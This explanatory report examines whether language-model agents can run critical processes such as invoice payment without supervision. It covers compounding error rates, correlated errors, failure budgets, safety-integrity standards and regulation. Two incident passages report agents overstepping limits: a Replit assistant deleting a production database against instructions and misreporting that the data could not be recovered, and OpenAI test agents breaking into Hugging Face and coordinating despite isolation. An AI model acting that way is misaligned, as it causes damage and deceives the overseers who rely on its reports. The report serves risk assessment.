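# Can language models run critical processes unsupervised? Error rates, compounding and the independence of errors

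## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and continues it. Since about 2023, developers have connected these models to other software, so that a model's output can open a file, query a database or move money. Engineers use the word "agent" for the combination of a model and a program that carries out its commands and feeds the results back to it. Companies that use agents need to know how much of a job an agent can do from beginning to end with nobody checking. The question is hardest for critical processes, where a wrong outcome costs money, breaks a law or hurts someone. The answer depends on how often the model gets one piece of work wrong, how those errors add up over many pieces, and whether one error makes another more likely.

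Suppose a company uses an agent to pay invoices in ten steps: open the e-mail, extract the supplier, amount and bank details, find the purchase order, compare prices and quantities, confirm that the goods arrived, look for an earlier payment of the same invoice, compare the bank account with the supplier's record, assign a ledger account, set a payment date, and release the money. A *step* is one unit of work whose output the next unit relies on, such as a tool call or a decision. A *run* is one execution of the whole process, here from the e-mail to the payment.

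Let p be the probability that a step is right. If errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step has no bearing on the others, two steps are both right with probability p × p, and a run of n steps contains no error with probability

p^n

| Probability that a step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
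| 0.999 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that is right 99% of the time would take about 904 of 1,000 invoices through the ten steps without an error. If the process had 100 steps, it would take about 366 through. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that this chance drops to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. For s = 0.5 and p = 0.999 that gives 693 steps, so cutting the error rate tenfold allows a run about ten times as long. They see this as encouraging for progress, whereas the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose 2023 version of the argument they adapt, drew the opposite conclusion.

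As Sinha and colleagues point out, the formula holds only if p stays the same throughout, errors are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same percentages, and also assumes independence, to argue for a new agent design. But Wang and colleagues call the formula only a baseline. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) treat it as a useful null model (a simple prediction to compare the data against), not a confirmed law.

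### Errors, failures and supervision

The formula gives the chance of a run without errors, but the company cares about the chance of a run without failures. An *error* is a wrong output or a wrong state at some step, which a later step may correct. A *failure* is a run whose outcome violates what the process must deliver. Suppose the agent makes an error by reading €1,580 as €1,850. If the comparison with the purchase order exposes the mismatch and the agent reads the invoice again, the run still succeeds. If the comparison misses it, the company overpays by €270 and the run is a failure.

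Wang and colleagues take this distinction from the older engineering of fault-tolerant computers. They add the easily overlooked case of an agent that completes its task but breaks a rule on the way. For example, sending one supplier's bank details to another is a failure even if the agent then pays the invoice correctly.

A *silent failure* is a failure that nothing in the process reports. The overpayment is silent if the ledger balances and the agent marks the invoice as done. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 507 business workflows with simulated customers and databases, and grades each attempt by the final state of the records. Many failed attempts changed the database with valid commands and ended normally, so an orderly log was poor evidence of a correct result. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Something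 had flagged a deviation in 31% of them. In 72%, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because every run in the sample had failed, the figures don't measure how often failures happen.

*Unsupervised* means that no person reviews a step or an outcome before it takes effect. An accountant who finds an overpayment in a quarterly audit is not supervising the process, because the money has already been paid. Chen and colleagues observe that long unattended operation rules out approving every action in advance.

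### Random and systematic error

A language model produces text in fragments called tokens. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and an error that appears in only some of them is called a random error. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a wrong answer, about one attempt in a hundred goes wrong, and nobody can tell in advance which one.

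A systematic error recurs in all or nearly all samples because the model gives most of the probability to a wrong answer. This may happen because its training data contained a misleading pattern or because the prompt leaves something out. For example, if an American supplier writes 03/04 for the fourth of March and a model reads it as the third of April, the model will probably make the same mistake on later attempts.

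Independent and systematic errors can produce the same error rate. Suppose an agent at one company has a 1% chance of misreading an invoice each time it reads one. At another company, one invoice in a hundred comes from the American supplier, and the agent misreads it every time. If both agents read each invoice three times and take the majority answer, the first company's error rate drops to about 3 in 10,000, because at least two of the three independent readings must be wrong. The second company's rate stays at 1 in 100, and the three matching answers make the mistake look well confirmed.

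Statisticians call the random part variance and the systematic part bias. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking a model the same questions many times. In one experiment they drew 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while bias did not change.

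How much repetition can help therefore depends on how much of the error is random, and that share varies widely. Hägele and colleagues found that it grew with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took. By contrast, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that most of the error was shared across repeated answers. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 openly available models to 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. In the median model, a component shared by all its answers to the same question accounted for 0.906 of the variance in error across questions. Averaging thirty answers cut the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% that would have been possible if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth. The models were fairly small, had their extended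 reasoning switched off, and were doing a task that encourages guessing. The 0.906 figure should therefore not be applied to invoices, but it does show that repetition may help very little.

The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k to measure consistency across whole runs. It is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. When success rates vary between tasks, pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power k, for k greater than 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on three quarters of its work and 0.8 on the rest, which averages 0.35. Squaring the average gives 0.12, but pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.19, because success clusters in the easy tasks.

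The 507 business workflows, which each model attempted 20 times, show the same clustering on a larger scale. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If every workflow had had that same chance of success, the model would have passed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of workflows, but Li and colleagues report that it did so on 47.5%. Its success therefore depends in large part on the workflow. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of workflows but every time on only 10.9%, so it had both successes and failures on more than three quarters of them. A second attempt by Qwen often changes the outcome, but without a reliable check nobody would know which attempt to keep.

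### Marginal rates, conditional rates and independence

The *marginal error rate* of a step is how often the step is wrong across all real runs that reach it. Its *conditional error rate* is how often it is wrong given what happened at other steps, or in other copies of the same step. Errors are *independent* when the two rates are equal, so that knowing one step or copy erred does not change the probability that another errs.

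An invoice process might have two steps, extracting the details and finding the purchase order. If each step is wrong on 100 of 10,000 invoices, its marginal error rate is 1%. If the errors are independent, the second step is wrong on 1% of the 100 invoices that the first got wrong, which is one invoice. But if blurred scans cause trouble at both steps, the second step might be wrong on 40 of those 100. Its conditional error rate would then be 40% after a wrong extraction and 0.6% after a correct one (60 of 9,900), while its marginal rate would still be 1%.

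| Of 10,000 invoices | Independent errors | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| First step wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Second step wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 40 |
| At least one wrong | 199 | 160 |
| Neither wrong | 9,801 | 9,840 |

A published "step accuracy" can be either a marginal or a conditional rate. Sinha and colleagues count a step as right if the update is right, whatever the state before it, which gives a marginal rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a paper on voting among copies, estimates a conditional rate from randomly selected steps with correct inputs. For the second step with blurred scans, the conditional error rate would be 0.6% instead of 1%.

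A language model's errors are not always independent of each other. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more when its context contains its own earlier errors. The Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect.

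### Two places where independence enters

Two calculations depend on errors being independent. The first multiplies the probabilities that each successive step of a run is right, which gives p^n for n steps that are each right with probability p. The second multiplies the probabilities that redundant copies, or a worker and its checker, are wrong. If each of two copies errs once in a hundred times, both should err together once in ten thousand.

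The counts in the invoice table can describe either a chain of two steps or two copies of one step. In a chain, an invoice is clean only if both steps are right. Independent errors would leave 9,801 clean invoices, while the shared cause leaves 9,840, so assuming independence is slightly pessimistic. With two copies, a payment goes wrong only if both copies err. Independent errors would produce one bad payment, but the shared cause produces 40, so assuming independence is optimistic by a factor of forty. The shared cause concentrates the errors on the same few invoices, which leaves more of the others clean but makes the second copy less likely to catch the first copy's errors.

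Measurements also suggest that errors are not independent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software calls, reports that GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9% of the time. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the gap may come from the grading, which covers only the last segment and the earlier checks that later work depends on. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though weaker models in the pool will account for some of that difference.

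Positive correlation between errors usually raises a chain's chance of a clean run, while errors that tend to avoid each other lower it. Two papers reach the opposite conclusion about positive correlation. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives an upper limit on the chance of a clean run that falls as errors become more positively correlated. For the two invoice steps with blurred scans, that limit is 97.6%, but the table shows 98.4%, so the limit cannot be right. The derivation starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of errors per run more variable. But if the average stays fixed, more errors in bad runs mean fewer in others. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that p^n must be an upper bound because an error at one step makes the next step harder. But the first error already rules out a clean run, so a second error doesn't lower the chance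 of one.

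## Setting the failure rate a critical process can bear

A company has to decide how many failures it can tolerate before it can tell whether a model that is right 99% of the time is good enough. That number depends on how often the process runs, how much harm a failure does, whether anyone notices it and whether anyone can undo it.

Suppose the company with the invoice process expands it from the ten steps already listed to 20. The agent now also checks the sender's address, the supplier's tax number, the currency, the arithmetic, the tax rate, the discount terms, any credit notes and the spending limit, and after the payment it reads the bank's confirmation and files the documents. The process runs 1,000 times a day, once for each invoice. The company tolerates a failure in 1 of 10,000 runs, which is one wrong payment every ten days, or about 36 a year.

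### From a budget to a failure rate

Let N be the number of runs a day, L the average loss from one failure, and B the loss per day that the company will accept. If a fraction f of the runs fail, the expected loss is N × f × L a day. To stay within the budget, the company needs

f ≤ B / (N × L)

If a process handles 1,000 invoices a day, a wrong payment costs €2,000 on average, and the managers accept a loss of €200 a day (20 cents per invoice), then the failure rate f can be at most 200 / (1,000 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 invoices a day and the same daily budget, f can be at most 1 in 100,000.

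The €2,000 is an average over failures that somebody notices and silent ones. Suppose a noticed failure costs €200, because a clerk phones the supplier and gets the money back, while a silent one costs €3,800, because the money has gone by the time an auditor finds the mistake. The tolerable rate then depends heavily on how many failures are silent:

| Share of failures that are silent | Average loss per failure | Tolerable failure rate |
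|---|---|---|
| 10% | €560 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 50% | €2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | €3,800 | 1 in 19,000 |

Noticing a failure only helps if the company can still do something about it. An honest supplier will return a mistaken payment, but a fraudster will have emptied the account. If nobody can get the money back, a noticed failure costs as much as a silent one, and the tolerable rate is 1 in 19,000 however good the alarm is.

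An unnoticed error can also cause many failures. If the agent saves the wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until someone notices. With one invoice a week and an audit every quarter, that could mean 13 wrong payments. A process that averages one failure every ten days may therefore run for long periods without any, then have many close together.

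### When a few failures are very large

Suppose that 999 failures in 1,000 cost €100 each, and the thousandth, a large transfer to a fraudster, costs €1.9 million. The average loss is still almost exactly €2,000, so the formula still gives 1 in 10,000. But with about 36 failures a year, the company would suffer the large loss roughly once in 27 years. In most years it would lose less than €4,000 and might conclude that its target was far too strict, but the large loss could bankrupt it. The average is a sensible guide only to losses that the company can survive many times over.

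Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which scored 15 models on two benchmarks. They define the risk from an agent as the probability that it breaks a rule times the expected severity when it does. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. Their severity scale still compresses the differences, because it gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. That ratio is four to one, compared with 19,000 to one in the invoice example.

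One remedy is to set a separate limit for each class of failure. The company might accept a wrong payment in 1 of 10,000 runs but a ruinous one only once in 100 years. At 365,000 runs a year, that is 1 in 36.5 million runs, a rate far too low to verify by testing the agent on invoices. It would do better to have ordinary software block any payment above a fixed sum, so that no error by the agent can cause a ruinous payment.

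Agents with access to live systems have already caused harm out of proportion to their tasks. In July 2025 an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database, meaning one that a live service depends on. Rabanser and colleagues recount that it had been instructed not to do this. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur who was using it, wrote that the assistant also reported the data as unrecoverable, but that a rollback then restored them. The damage stayed small because the deletion was reversible. If the rollback had failed, he would have lost the records he was building the software for.

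The second case is much larger. In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. If the agents had simply failed the test, OpenAI would have lost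 only a test result. Because hundreds of agents acted together, a failure rate per agent would have been little help in estimating the size of the loss.

An agent can also make a failure worse while trying to repair it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that companies will let agents respond to outages, and that one day an agent's repeated repair attempts will worsen a complex outage before any person gets involved. He reports no case of this happening. Similarly, an agent at the invoice company might discover a wrong payment and send three more to correct it.

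### Targets in established engineering

Engineers who build emergency shutdown systems and railway signals also start from a tolerable risk. Many of them use IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that electrical, electronic or programmable systems carry out. A safety function is a protective action, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The standard sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest.

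For a function that rarely has to act, the level limits the average probability that it fails when needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the probability band for each level and the corresponding risk reduction, which is the factor by which the function makes the harmful event rarer. For a function that acts often or all the time, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, which makes such equipment, lists those bands.

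| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The IEC, which publishes the standard, illustrates the method with a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years (IEC, 2022). A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to one death in about 800 years. Since 80 lies between 10 and 100, the function needs level 1.

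The levels describe the protective function, not the process it protects, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 does not put the invoice process at level 3. A closer counterpart to the protective function is the step that compares the bank account with the supplier's record. If the agent would otherwise send 1 payment in 100 to a wrong account and the company tolerates 1 in 10,000, the comparison has to catch 99 of every 100 wrong accounts. This reduces the risk by a factor of 100, which is the top of level 1. The comparison must achieve this rate on the invoices the agent got wrong, which may be harder to check than the average invoice.

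One wrong payment in ten days is about 0.004 failures an hour, roughly 400 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that level 1 allows. The company can accept this rate because its failures cost money but don't injure anyone.

The numerical bands also cover only part of what the standard demands. The calculations behind them concern random hardware failures. Software errors and mistakes in the specification are systematic, and IEC says it introduced the levels because systematic failures are important. It cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which the specification was the primary cause of 44%, and in more than 60% the fault was present before the system went into service. Each level therefore also sets requirements for how developers specify, build, test and change a system. A language model that met the numerical band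 in a test would still have to satisfy those requirements to meet the level.

Even for hardware, the calculated risk reduction depends on assumptions. In a worked example from the 61508 Association, a system that protects against excess pressure reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor falls to 295 when the calculation includes tests that miss some faults and a higher chance that duplicated parts fail from a shared cause.

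Civil aviation sets its targets by severity. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator for makers of large aircraft, pairs each class of failure with an acceptable probability:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | About 10^-3 or less |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
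| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to a single way of failing, and the limit for the whole aircraft is a hundred times higher. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the objective became fewer than one. Assuming that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of 10^-7 per flight hour, or 10^-9.

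The FAA generally considers a calculated failure rate insufficient by itself, because the inputs are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and that manufacturers eliminate significant latent failures (those that stay hidden until something else goes wrong) as far as is practical. Under the single-failure rule, an agent that could ruin the company with one wrong output would be unacceptable at any error rate. The company would need a second safeguard that still works when the agent fails, such as the payment limit.

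### Is it enough to match people?

A company might skip this arithmetic and require only that the agent's error rate be no higher than that of the clerk it replaces. This standard has some merit, because the company already tolerates the clerk's errors and would pay more for the same quality if it rejected an agent with the same error rate.

Safety engineers have tabulated human error rates for decades. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which J. C. Williams published in the 1980s, gives a nominal error rate of 0.02 (range 0.007 to 0.045) for a routine, well-practised task that a person does quickly and that requires little skill. The rate is 0.0004 (range 0.00008 to 0.009) for a completely familiar task that a trained and motivated person does several times an hour, with time to correct mistakes. Analysts use these rates, which were not measured on people paying invoices,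 as starting points and raise them for conditions such as time pressure.

Even the lower rate means 4 errors in 10,000 for a single task, four times what the company tolerates for a whole run of 20 steps. If a department of clerks meets the target, it is because people catch most of the errors. A colleague countersigns, a supplier phones about a missing payment, or the clerk notices an odd total. If the company removes the colleagues as well as the clerk, the agent has to match the department's failure rate after these corrections, which is lower than one clerk's error rate.

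Failures can also cluster very differently in two processes with the same average failure rate. If one of ten clerks sharing the work misreads American dates, the mistake affects about a tenth of the American supplier's invoices and a colleague may spot it, whereas a model with the same habit misreads them all. If a software update makes the agent send 500 payments to the wrong accounts on one day in 5,000, the average is still 1 in 10,000, but the company may see nothing wrong for 13 years before all 500 failures happen in a day.

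People may also notice human mistakes more easily than agents' mistakes. Hochstein argues that colleagues know how to reason about each other's behaviour, while agents make different kinds of mistakes and pursue their goals in unexpected ways. He thinks more capable models may become harder to predict. His evidence is the attack on Hugging Face, a single case that doesn't show how often people notice each kind of error. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts left orderly logs. This offers some support, but it doesn't show whether a clerk's failures in the same workflows would have been easier to notice.

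Human errors are not independent either. Clerks learn from the same manual, fill in the same forms and get tired at the same time of the month, and a clerk who trusts a colleague may countersign without looking. Once someone finds an agent's systematic error, a single correction can remove it from all later runs, whereas a manager would have to retrain each clerk.

The company should compare the failure rate times the average loss. If 10% of the department's failures are silent and 50% of the agent's are, then at the costs in the first table an agent failure costs €2,000 on average and a human one €560. The agent therefore has to fail 3.6 times less often to do equally well. These percentages are invented, and a company would need to count its own. But an agent with the same error rate as the department can still be a worse choice, and one with a higher rate can be a better choice if its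 failures are easier to notice and reverse.

### What regulators currently accept

Aviation regulators are furthest along in writing rules for machine learning, but their rules do not yet cover language models that work alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes four levels of AI, from level 0, which only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) states that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". It would exempt some tools from formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk.

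EASA proposed its first rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and only systems that learn from data by supervised or unsupervised methods. They are to be extended later to generative AI, which includes language models. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that explores level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present, and took comments until 12 August. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet the existing objectives.

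The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factories. The agencies warn that models of a physical process can become less accurate over time and that AI may bypass safety procedures. Marcus Fowler, head of Darktrace Federal, told SC Media (*CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*) that the guidance urges caution about relying primarily on language models for safety decisions, because they are unpredictable and hard to explain. His company sells security products for such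 systems, so he is not a neutral source.

The AI Act sets no numerical failure rate. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or override its output and to stop it. It does not generally require a person to approve each output in advance, so it leaves some room for processes that are unsupervised in the sense used here. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions for use.

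Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paying suppliers' invoices is not on the list, so the company in the example has to choose its 1 in 10,000 itself.

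## Dividing the target among the steps, with and without independence

The invoice company tolerates a failure in 1 of 10,000 runs, and each run has 20 steps. If it divides that allowance evenly, each step may go wrong in 5 of every million runs. At 1,000 invoices a day, any given step would then err about once in 200 days. This division keeps the whole run within its target even if one error makes another more or less likely, although the best-known argument about long runs assumes that errors are independent.

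### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument in 2023 at a New York University debate on whether language models need sensory experience to understand anything. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("An autoregressive LLM always errs"), reproduces the posts in which he explained it. "Autoregressive" means that the model produces its text token by token. All possible texts then form a tree that branches at every token, and some of the paths through it are correct answers. If each new token has a probability e of leaving the correct paths, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

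(1 − e)^n

This is the formula p^n again, with tokens in place of steps, so at e = 1% the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 tokens, or roughly 50 English words. LeCun granted that training can make e smaller, but he held that the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

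Like p^n, the formula assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no correction. It also assumes that every error makes the answer wrong.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes to test the assumptions. LeCun has not always stated that his argument assumes independent errors. His Harvard slides omit this, but he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. By September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

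### Can a model recover from an error?

Some early critics disputed the assumption that models never correct themselves. The writer Gwern, commenting on the LessWrong essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, pointed out that a model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then revise it. The probability of error can therefore fall after it rises, whereas under LeCun's formula it can only rise.

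Another participant, Razied, defended LeCun by arguing that a model trained on human writing has seen few examples of the kind of mistake it makes. If it is commenting on a chess game and wrongly writes that a player has captured the queen, it continues as if this were true and ends up suggesting nonsensical moves. Razied later tried again with GPT-4, which played legal moves for about 30 moves before it lost track of the board. Razied also showed mathematically that the longer a model's text gets, the less it resembles anything a human would be likely to write. The essay's author replied that text can be correct even if a person would be unlikely to write it.

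Miranda proposes a model in which an agent can recover from errors. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off track with probability a, and one that is off track gets back with probability r. The share of runs on track settles at r/(a + r) instead of falling to zero. With a = 1%, 36.6% of runs are still on track after 100 steps if the agent never recovers, 56.6% are on track if r is 1%, and 90.9% if r is 10%. Miranda wants to compare this model with LeCun's on systems in which a separate program rejects invalid steps, such as Lean's checker for formal proofs, but has not reported results.

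In the invoice process, the agent can recover from an error only before it transfers the money, because it can't take back a transfer. For example, it can still correct a misread amount when it compares the invoice with the purchase order.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute that every token carries the same risk. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine. With separate error rates for the two groups, the chance of a correct answer is about

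(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

They expect e_non to approach zero as the context grows, and k to grow more slowly than n or stop growing. Long answers would then be correct far more often than LeCun's formula predicts.

Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the rest are always right. The whole answer is correct with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. If the same average number of errors were spread over all 1,000 tokens, at 0.1% each, the probability would be 36.8%, so concentrating the errors in a tenth of the tokens does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. It helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. If the answer becomes four times as long but the key tokens only double to 200, the chance of a correct answer is 13.4%, compared with 1.8% when every token has an error rate of 0.1%.

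The evidence that k grows slowly is thin. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and another in which altering 5–10% of strategically chosen tokens flipped a model's decisions. Neither study measured where models make errors. A constant share of 9% would also mean that k grows in proportion to n, which would again give exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues present slow growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that no one has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They leave for future work how errors in tokens relate to errors in reasoning steps, which matter more for agents. In the invoice process, every step is a decision or a result that later work relies on, so the company can't assume that errors in most steps would be harmless.

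Some measurements show accuracy falling faster than exponentially. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a sudden drop in accuracy on repetitive tasks, typically at lengths between about 10 and 300. Language models can take in around 100,000 tokens or more, so the drop was not caused by exceeding their input limit. The study explains it with a statistical model in which correctness at each position influences correctness at all the others. Without that influence, the statistical model gives exponential decay.

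Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied arithmetic and other repetitive tasks with a single right output. They attribute errors to small inaccuracies in attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) that add up until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, though it deviated on some. If they are right, a model that makes no mistakes on a short task may still fail on a longer version of it.

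### Limits that need no independence

The company can divide its allowance without settling any of this. Suppose each of the 20 steps is wrong in 5% of runs, or 500 of 10,000. If no run ever contains more than one error, the errors spoil 20 × 500 = 10,000 runs, which is all of them. If all the errors fall in the same runs, they spoil only 500. No other arrangement can spoil more runs than the first or fewer than the second. With a marginal error rate of e at each of n steps, therefore,

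1 − ne ≤ chance of an error-free run ≤ 1 − e

When ne is greater than 1, the lower limit is zero. The lower limit follows from Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The upper limit holds because an error-free run requires every step to be right.

| Error rate at each of 20 steps | Lowest possible share of error-free runs | Share if errors are independent | Highest possible share |
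|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 1% | 80% | 81.8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 98.02% | 99.9% |
| 0.0005% (5 per million) | 99.99% | 99.9900005% | 99.9995% |

At an error rate of 5% per step, the company knows almost nothing about how many of its runs will be free of errors until it knows how the errors depend on each other. A rate of 5 per million at each step is enough to meet its target of 99.99% error-free runs whatever the dependence, even in the worst case, where no two errors fall in the same run. If all the errors fell in the same runs, each step could err 100 times per million, but the company would first have to establish that they do.

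The steps don't need equal shares. By Boole's inequality, the process meets its target as long as their error rates add up to no more than 100 per million. Ordinary software can check an invoice's arithmetic almost without error, while reading a blurred scan is hard. If software handled ten of the steps with practically no errors, the agent could make 10 errors per million at each of the other ten.

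The target is for failures, but the limit on errors at each step assumes that every error causes one. If later steps corrected nine out of ten errors, wherever they arose, the agent could make 50 errors per million at each step and meet the target. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that a run without errors can't fail. If the company's instructions name the wrong tax rate, the agent may follow them at every step and still pay the wrong amount.

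### Only the error rate after a clean history counts

The limits above use marginal rates. An exact result needs the conditional rates, but only some of them. Let h₁ be the probability that the first step is wrong, h₂ the probability that the second is wrong when the first was right, and so on, so that each h is the error rate of a step after a clean history. The chain rule of probability then gives

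chance of an error-free run = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

This holds whether or not the events are independent. For the two steps with blurred scans, the error rates given no earlier error are 1% and about 0.6%. The product of the success rates is 0.99 × 0.99394, or 98.4%, which matches the 9,840 clean invoices in the earlier table.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use the chain rule to prove a guarantee for systems that check each intermediate result before they continue. Suppose that, after a correct history, a result that passes the check is wrong with probability at most α. If some result always passes, all N steps are right with probability at least (1 − α)^N, without any independence between steps. To keep the chance of failure below δ in the worst case, a system needs

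α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For 20 steps and δ = 1/10,000, this comes to 5.0002 errors per million. The company's simple division gives 5, which is negligibly stricter. Liu and colleagues note that a system that can repair its errors might do well enough with a higher error rate.

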